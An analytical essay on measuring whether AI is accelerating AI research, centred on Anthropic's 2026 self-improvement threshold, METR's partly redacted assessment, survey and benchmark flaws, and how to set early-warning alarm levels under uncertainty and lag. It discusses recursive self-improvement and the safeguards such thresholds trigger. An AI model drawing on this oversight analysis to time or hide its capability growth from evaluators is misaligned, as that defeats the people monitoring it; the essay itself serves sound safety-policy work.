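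A company where AI writes most of the code found no significant speed-up, which is good evidence that the share of code AI writes doesn't translate directly into faster progress. OpenAI gave a reason to expect this in its September report. As AI takes over some tasks, the ones it can't do take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could meet this broad definition without speeding up the whole research process. Faster releases don't prove faster progress, since a company can release twice as many models and improve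 each one half as much.

The difference still matters because Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether progress has accelerated. The October finding directly addresses that question, while Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't indicate how large the effect was. A company also has a reason to be cautious in a document that could trigger stricter safeguards, and to sound more enthusiastic in an interview.

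More output also needs more checking. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. If AI-written experiments need similar corrections, a laboratory that doubles its output could spend much of the extra time on review.

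Even if AI's effect on productivity were measured reliably, estimates of its effect on progress would still differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it had observed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research interpreted this as an uplift of about 40-fold, but his own guess was about fivefold.

### The missing counterfactual

Measuring how much AI has sped up progress requires knowing how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Laboratories have also been buying chips, hiring people, inventing training methods and working harder on the abilities that benchmarks measure, all of which can raise the measured pace.

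The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, apparently without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Almost a year later, AI tools were still slowing down the experienced developers in METR's study. So if a company's models start to improve twice as fast, that alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

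The estimated acceleration also depends on when the analyst assumes it began. Anthropic's own figures for the capabilities index, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, show growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The higher figure rests largely on Claude Mythos Preview, which was reportedly larger than the Opus models. The paper suggests that the jump may be temporary if the model's size explains it, and that Anthropic may also have tuned its models more heavily for its own benchmarks.

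To check for benchmark tuning, a company could track a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's in December. If benchmark scores accelerated but improvements in loss did not, the cause would probably be later training or the tests themselves. Loss alone would be a poor measure of progress, though, because it would miss the direct gains from reinforcement learning.

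To allow for extra compute, the company could train one small model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using the same number of calculations for each. Any difference in performance would then come from better methods and data. But the size of the gain can depend on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of training compute and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. A laboratory's measured efficiency can therefore rise because it bought more chips, even if it discovered nothing new.

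That does not show who produced the better methods. A company could log who proposed, built and tested each improvement in its final training run, then train a model without the improvements that came from AI and measure how much worse it is. OpenAI's interviews are a rough version of such a log. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A log would not show how long people would have taken to find the same improvements without AI. If they would have found an important improvement a week later, AI saved only a week.

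The best evidence would probably come from an experiment on whole teams, in which a company gives a new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams two months before the others. Each team would need its own fixed supply of chips, because otherwise teams with the model could use chips that the other teams need. For example, if two teams share a cluster and run 100 experiments each, and one then gets the new agents and runs 150, the other has room for only 50. The team with agents would seem three times as productive as the other, even though the total number of experiments hasn't changed.

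Such an experiment would measure only the new model's advantage over the model the other teams kept using. To measure AI's total contribution, some teams would have to work without any AI, which few companies would accept while racing their competitors.

Records of compute, staffing and the origin of ideas would be cheaper, but they are also the records companies most want to keep from competitors. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

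## How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met in 2026

METR examined that evidence while Anthropic was deciding whether it had met its own threshold for self-improvement. In February 2026 the company argued that its latest model was not close to automating AI research, but by 10 November it had declared the threshold met. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports from that year and agreed both times that the risk was low. But it found the February argument inadequate and thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July.

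### February: a survey of sixteen people

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It concentrated on AI research, which it understands best, and treated that field as an early proxy for others. It reasoned that a model that can't fully automate AI research is unlikely to automate, say, weapons research.

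Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey's crucial question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

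An answer that coarse can't support a claim of very low risk. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, each would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

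The way Anthropic followed up matters more than the one missing answer. It went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had misread the question and given an answer implying less risk kept that answer. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

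METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. A survey about replacing junior staff could easily miss such a speedup.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. Its tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's report to go on.

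Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the model's release. A certifier deciding in February from the report alone would have had good reason to refuse, even though the report's conclusion was right. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

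Anthropic revised its threshold again in July. By Cotra's summary, the new threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic could no longer base its argument on what the model couldn't do, so it argued instead that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

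METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

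METR seems right about this. The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would take it to mean that the company was comfortably below the threshold of 2. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is almost no evidence about whether the true factor was above or below 2.

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible that they [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The term "early warning" fits a threshold that a company can cross while the danger is still low. Anthropic may therefore have crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before anyone outside the company said so publicly.

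### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day as that review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

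METR's access was unusually deep. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the qualification about tasks in its opening, which says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

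### How the index produces a factor of 1.9

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, explains that Anthropic combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method is item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

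expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives every model a value of C, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks become a problem. If a model's improvement raises a(C − D) from 0 to 1, its expected score rises from 50% to 73%. The same improvement from 3 to 4 raises the score only from 95% to 98%, a gain that a few faulty questions could hide. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this range.

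Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later line's slope by the earlier one's. METR's estimates of this ratio, with the break between the lines in October 2025, depend heavily on the choices made in calculating them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
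| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. Which explanation is correct matters a lot, because 1.4 is well short of a doubling.

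The difference between 1.9 times the earlier growth rate and twice that rate is small. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's earlier rate as about 15.5 points a year. Anthropic's best score would rise by 29.5 points in a year at 1.9 times that rate, and by 31 at twice the rate. That gap of about 1.5 points is only slightly larger than the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

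### How much of it was AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

The guess of 80% probably satisfies Anthropic's condition, which is that a doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI. METR's central figures would fall short if the threshold counted only the acceleration that AI caused. METR's benchmark estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that increase would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the pace had fully doubled, AI's share would make it only 1.8 times as fast.

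METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

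METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. The threshold depends on both the benchmark analysis and the 80% figure. Outside readers can therefore examine only part of the basis for it, because they have to take the 80% figure on trust.

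Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. From an estimate of how much a particular training method helped, a competitor could learn which method to copy, and publishing it in METR's report might have sped up the progress the report was meant to track. But the secrecy also protects the company from criticism, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions and suggested that Congress obtain the full report.

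Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the benchmark scores. That may be true, but METR also cautioned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The full report might persuade more people without settling the matter.

The assessment's independence is open to question for other reasons too. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

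None of this suggests that METR exaggerated the acceleration. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have had little reason to announce that the company had probably reached, or nearly reached, a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

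### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to tell investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose important risks, so a statement about a voluntary safety policy appeared in a document with legal consequences.

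On 6 November Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that the pace had roughly doubled and had attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which seemed to satisfy both of the policy's conditions. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

Cotra's reading is fair, though it doesn't necessarily follow from the numbers. Anthropic could have pointed to the estimate of 1.9, or to the 1.4 that METR got with other developers' models, or argued that only AI's share of the acceleration should count. But the condition covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. With a measured pace of 1.9 and models that were still improving, the company would have found it hard to deny that it expected to reach 2.

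Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November, this time to state that it had met the threshold. It based the statement on its expectations of future models. The system card for its newest released model, however, stated that this model had not met the threshold.

The pace of progress over a year can't change much in eight days, so the two amendments probably differ because Anthropic changed its forecasts or its interpretation of the policy. Publishing METR's assessment may also have made "may imminently meet" harder to defend, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

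### How the two statements fit together

The prospectus and the system card are consistent because the prospectus describes the pace of research the company expects, while the system card describes one model that people can already use. Suppose Anthropic's research advances 1.8 times as fast as before with its newest released model, and the company expects it to advance 2.2 times as fast with a model it is still training. The system card can correctly state that the released model falls short of a doubling, and the company can correctly declare that it expects to exceed one.

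Testing only released models would have missed part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 times in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and that adding more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Anthropic had also disclosed in August that it was using a model, called Model 2, that it didn't plan to release, and its internal pace could depend on that model.

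The word "expect" makes the threshold useful as a warning, because observed speed is a lagging indicator. But Anthropic's declaration therefore depends on a forecast, and its redactions included forecasts. Outsiders can calculate whether the growth rate of past benchmark scores doubled, but they have no comparable way to check what a company expects of a model that only its staff have seen.

This would be a bigger problem if Anthropic had denied meeting the threshold. By declaring it met early, a company takes on obligations sooner than it has to, so there is less reason to suspect its forecast. But a company that wanted to delay those obligations could use the same wording to predict that progress would slow down, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

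The choice of baseline also affected the result. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, a month before progress on Epoch AI's public index accelerated by 90%, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period. If the two indices were comparable, recent progress would be about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) as fast as in the two years before April 2024. Much of that increase would have come from reasoning models and reinforcement learning, not from AI's help with research. Anthropic's July wording, "fastest sustained rate", leads to the more demanding comparison with the faster period, which is sensible if the purpose is to isolate what AI adds.

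### How sceptics read the same data

One sceptical reading is that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz considers this reading valid for the public models alone, since their scores could reflect a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose Anthropic's old rate was 15.5 points a year and the step added 14 points. Its best score would rise by 29.5 points in the first year, the same as if progress had become 1.9 times as fast. The two cases would differ in the second year, when the score would rise by 15.5 points after a single step but by 29.5 if the faster pace had lasted.

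The size of Mythos could explain such a step, but some evidence counts against this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* guessed that training the model took about 10^27 operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, although that may still have been high for Anthropic. METR found that training compute did not explain the acceleration, and Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out a single step. There could still have been several favourable steps close together, and a year is a short time to distinguish those from a lasting change.

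Other doubts are about what the index measures. METR thinks the link between benchmark scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain, and it listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower. It also listed reasons the figure could be too low, such as AI being closer to automating research than the evidence suggests. Sceptics can reasonably point to the bottom of the range, 1.1, but they would need to show why that analysis is better than the one that gives 2.9.

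The acceleration could also be real but have other causes. A new training method could have raised the pace in late 2025, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40% faster in 2024. METR's confidence is about training compute, so the compute that Anthropic spent on experiments could still have contributed a lot. Tadepalli's calculation that AI accounts for less than half is based on that contribution.

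In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but doubts that they make an intelligence explosion inevitable. Davidson splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour leads to more research, and more research leads to better models. Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger than before, because labour has grown quickly in response to modest gains in capability.

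The evidence on the second stage is more mixed. If a shortage of chips for experiments were already a hard limit, extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace, so Davidson thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But chips could still become the limit a little later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case progress would depend on how quickly companies could build bigger clusters.

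For the third stage, Davidson notes that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts AI's role therefore has to explain the faster progress another way, and the obvious alternative is that research effort now produces bigger gains than it used to. That would also strengthen the loop once AI does take over more of the work.

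Davidson came to think an explosion somewhat more likely, but still thought it could go either way. Even if progress did not keep accelerating, Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that people could cope with that pace.

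## Setting the line when measurements are uncertain and late

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July 2026. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, because an event with a 40% chance of having happened is plausible even though it probably did not happen. Whether Anthropic should have declared a crossing in July therefore depended on how sure the rule required Anthropic to be.

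### Two errors and what they cost

A company can declare that a threshold has been crossed when it hasn't (a false alarm) or fail to declare a crossing that has happened (a miss). A false alarm makes the company pay for security and monitoring it doesn't need yet, slows its research, and may let a less careful competitor gain ground. After a miss, AI systems accelerate research without the safeguards the threshold was meant to trigger. Some possible results, such as the theft of a model's weights, are irreversible.

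Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the chance that the crossing has happened. Staying silent costs pM on average, and declaring costs (1 − p)F. Declaring is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing is as harmful as declaring one falsely, the company should declare a crossing once it is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the company should declare once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%.

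Neither cost is easy to estimate, but F depends heavily on what the declaration triggers. A report to the government costs little, so a small chance of a crossing justifies it, whereas halting all training costs a great deal and calls for more confidence. F is also smaller when the measured quantity keeps rising, because after a false alarm the company would have needed the safeguards a few months later anyway.

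By the same formula, when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the burden of proof should be on the developer to show that its model is below the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, requires safeguards if a model has a dangerous ability or if the developer can't produce "reasonably strong evidence" that it doesn't. To produce such evidence, the developer finds tasks that anyone with the ability could do, and shows that the model fails them even after a serious effort to elicit the ability. An outside organisation reviews the result and shares in the final decision.

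According to Zinner, Anthropic's July wording requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration. But it only has to be plausible that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The standard of proof is therefore fairly high for the speed and low for its cause, which seems sensible given how hard the cause is to establish.

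### An estimate close to the limit

Suppose the limit is 2 times the old pace and the 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, the range from METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index. The calculation below is only an illustration, because that interval comes from one analysis of one index, and other choices gave quite different figures.

Assume that the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is

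(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 = 0.159

If the median is METR's estimate of 1.9, the limit of 2 lies (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above it, and the chance of being over the limit is about 37%. However, the middle of the interval on the log scale is √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. If that is the median, the chance is about 56%.

The two readings fall on opposite sides of 50%, so if the company declares a crossing whenever one is more likely than not, its decision will depend on a technical choice that few readers would notice. The choice matters less if one error is worse than the other. At 37%, the company should declare a crossing if a miss is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 56%, the minimum ratio is 0.8. Anyone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should therefore want a declaration on either reading.

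Suppose whoever bears the burden of proof needs 90% confidence. With the same standard deviation, a developer could show the true value was below 2 only if its median estimate was under 1.63, and a regulator could show it was above 2 only if the median was over 2.45. With a median of 1.9, neither could succeed, so whoever had the burden would lose. Mowshowitz gives METR's overall interval as roughly 1.3 to 3, which would widen the range of medians where neither could succeed from 1.63–2.45 to 1.52–2.63.

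The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to measure. A developer that has to rule out having crossed the threshold benefits from better data, because a narrower uncertainty interval lets it keep working closer to the threshold, but if the regulator has to prove the crossing, the developer benefits from imprecise data.

### How early the alarm must sound

The decision rule covers uncertainty but not delay. An early-warning threshold has to be low enough that the safeguards are ready before the model reaches the real limit.

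Suppose ability doubles every D days, tests come every T days and safeguards take S days to build. In the worst case, ability passes the alarm level just after a test. Nobody notices for T days, and the safeguards take another S days. By then ability has grown by a factor of 2^((T+S)/D), so the alarm must sit at this fraction of the limit:

2^(−(T+S)/D)

METR's template calls for tests at least every six months, so T = 182 days. If ability doubles every 105 days, the alarm must be set at 30% of the limit even if safeguards can be put in place immediately. If they take another 91 days, it must be set at about 16.5%.

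METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months (about 110 days), which changes the figures only slightly. But the doubling time has been falling. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

| Doubling time | Alarm level with tests every 182 days | With 91 days for safeguards as well |
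|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 55% of the limit | 41% |
| 185 days (2024) | 51% | 36% |
| 135 days (2025) | 39% | 25% |
| 110 days (METR, November 2026) | 32% | 18% |
| 55 days (if it halves again) | 10% | 3% |

A company that set its alarm at 36% of the limit in 2024 and left it there would now get too little warning. At today's rate, ability would rise from 36% to 100% of the limit in about 162 days, but the safeguards might not be ready until day 273, almost four months later.

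The doubling time could also shrink during the wait if the acceleration compounds, as Cotra thinks it could. If the first doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, the alarm has to be set at 12% of the limit instead of 18%.

Testing more often helps much more than estimating D better. Testing every 30 days would raise the alarm level from 18% to 47%, and having the safeguards ready in advance would raise it to 83%. METR's template also requires new tests whenever a model's effective compute is at least four times that of the last model tested. Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule automatically shortens the time between tests when progress speeds up.

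T should include the time needed to run the tests and report the results. METR's time-horizon tests take at least one to two weeks, and the results can be published significantly later. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's reports cover events up to a month earlier, a delay that would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems long. Adding two weeks for testing and a month for reporting to T would lower the alarm level from 18% to 14%.

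OpenAI's critic proposed a two-month time horizon as a limit, which is about 330 working hours. An alarm set at 18% of that limit would go off at 59 hours. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about 40 hours, so the alarm would be about two months of progress away. But ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that error lowers the alarm to 26 hours, which models have already passed.

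Measurement error can also set off the alarm too early. Naam calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times Google's at 80% success. If a limit is meant to apply to real research, a 33-fold overstatement would set off the alarm about five doublings early, or a year and a half at the current doubling rate. A company could reasonably consider this too cautious, but it would need its own records of real work to show the size of the overstatement.

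The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but it rises in steps as new models arrive. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. A model just under the alarm level could have a successor well above it, which is a reason to test every new model before the company uses it for research. The uneven scale that Fithian found has little effect here, because the distortion is largest below half an hour.

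### Why a change of speed shows up late

A threshold on the speed of progress has an additional delay, because speed is a lagging indicator. A company does the research, trains a model, tests it and adds one point to a chart. It needs several points to tell a new trend from an unusually good model.

Suppose a company's best score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, as Anthropic's had, and the pace suddenly doubled. The scores would pull ahead of the old trend by 1.3 points a month. If individual models' scores typically differ from the trend by 3 points, it would take almost five months for the gap to reach 6 points, which would be fairly convincing evidence that the pace had changed. By then, the company would have made more progress than it used to make in nine months.

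Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, Anthropic added a week later that this had already happened. The prospectus also acknowledges that much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators".

A short history of scores limits how much anyone can conclude about a trend. On one benchmark, WeirdML V2, Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it had little statistical power to detect a break in the trend.

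It can be clear that progress has sped up but unclear why. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer argues that Anthropic's acceleration may have nothing to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, and Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later.

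This is a good argument about how the acceleration began. It also means that Anthropic's comparison period may have been slow for the company, even though the industry had already sped up. But Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, and still thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR reached a similar view after seeing internal evidence. If Anthropic and METR are right, nostalgebraist could be correct about 2025 and Anthropic's declaration could still be justified.

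### Signals that come earlier

Leading indicators appear before a crossing, but most are further from the thing that matters.

| Signal | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During training | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Amount of code merged | Daily | More code isn't necessarily more research |
| Task tests | Once a model is trained | The tasks are tidier than real research |
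| Trend in capability scores | After several models | The faster research has already happened |

Pretraining loss looks especially attractive as a measure because a developer can track it while a model is still training. Kaplan writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

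OpenAI's loss data show how hard such a signal is to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's codebase. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, and an alarm based on this measure alone would have gone off in the spring.

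But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. Two years of progress at the old rate is 0.044. The new pace would use that up in about four months, and the faster fall seems to have lasted longer. The old rate includes the stalled years, though, so the real backlog was probably larger.

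Capability indices have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text. So far, a rule based on loss would have given a very different answer from one based on capability scores.

Changes in code output appear even earlier. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before. The estimate still has some use as an early warning, because researchers' output should double well before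 the pace of progress does.

### Forecasts, combinations and expected models

A company can also forecast when it will reach the limit, but forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a January 2026 prediction that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. By early March, that already seemed much too low. In November, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, although on a newer set of tasks.

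Anthropic's threshold also depends on a forecast, which can draw on models that outsiders never see. Mowshowitz reports that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. But the November filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company could address this by giving an outside evaluator a dated forecast and a probability before each training run. After a few models, the evaluator would know whether to trust the company's next forecast.

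Combining indicators is probably the most useful remedy. Suppose there are three indicators with independent errors, and each detects 70% of real crossings in time and gives a false alarm in 20% of cases where there is no crossing.

| Rule | Crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 70% | 20% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 49% |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 10% |
| All three | 34% | 1% |

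Requiring two out of three indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the indicators fail together, as two benchmark scores probably would if the company had trained its models on similar tasks. A combination of loss, staff records and task tests is better.

Continuous monitoring shortens T, and it needn't be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can run part of a benchmark first and the rest only if the early results come close to an area of concern. However, frequent checks produce more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate still has a 46% chance of going off at least once in a year. A similar problem arises when a developer approves a long series of changes to one system. Waiting for a second alarm a month later would remove most of the false ones, but ability would grow by about a fifth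 in the meantime.

### Is a sharp line arbitrary?

The exact position of a threshold at twice the old pace of progress is arbitrary. A laboratory progressing at 1.97 times its old pace is practically the same as one at 2.03, but only the second has crossed the threshold. This objection is stronger if Lewis is right that AI capability has no good scale, because "twice as fast" then depends partly on the choice of index.

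The line is arbitrary, as the objection says, but so are many useful rules. Driving at 49 kilometres an hour is hardly safer than driving at 50, yet a speed limit of 50 is useful because drivers and police can use the same number without agreeing on how dangerous the road is. AI companies need a similar shared reference point. A company will be more willing to slow down if it can see what would oblige its competitors to do the same, which it can't if the rule is to slow down "when progress becomes worrying".

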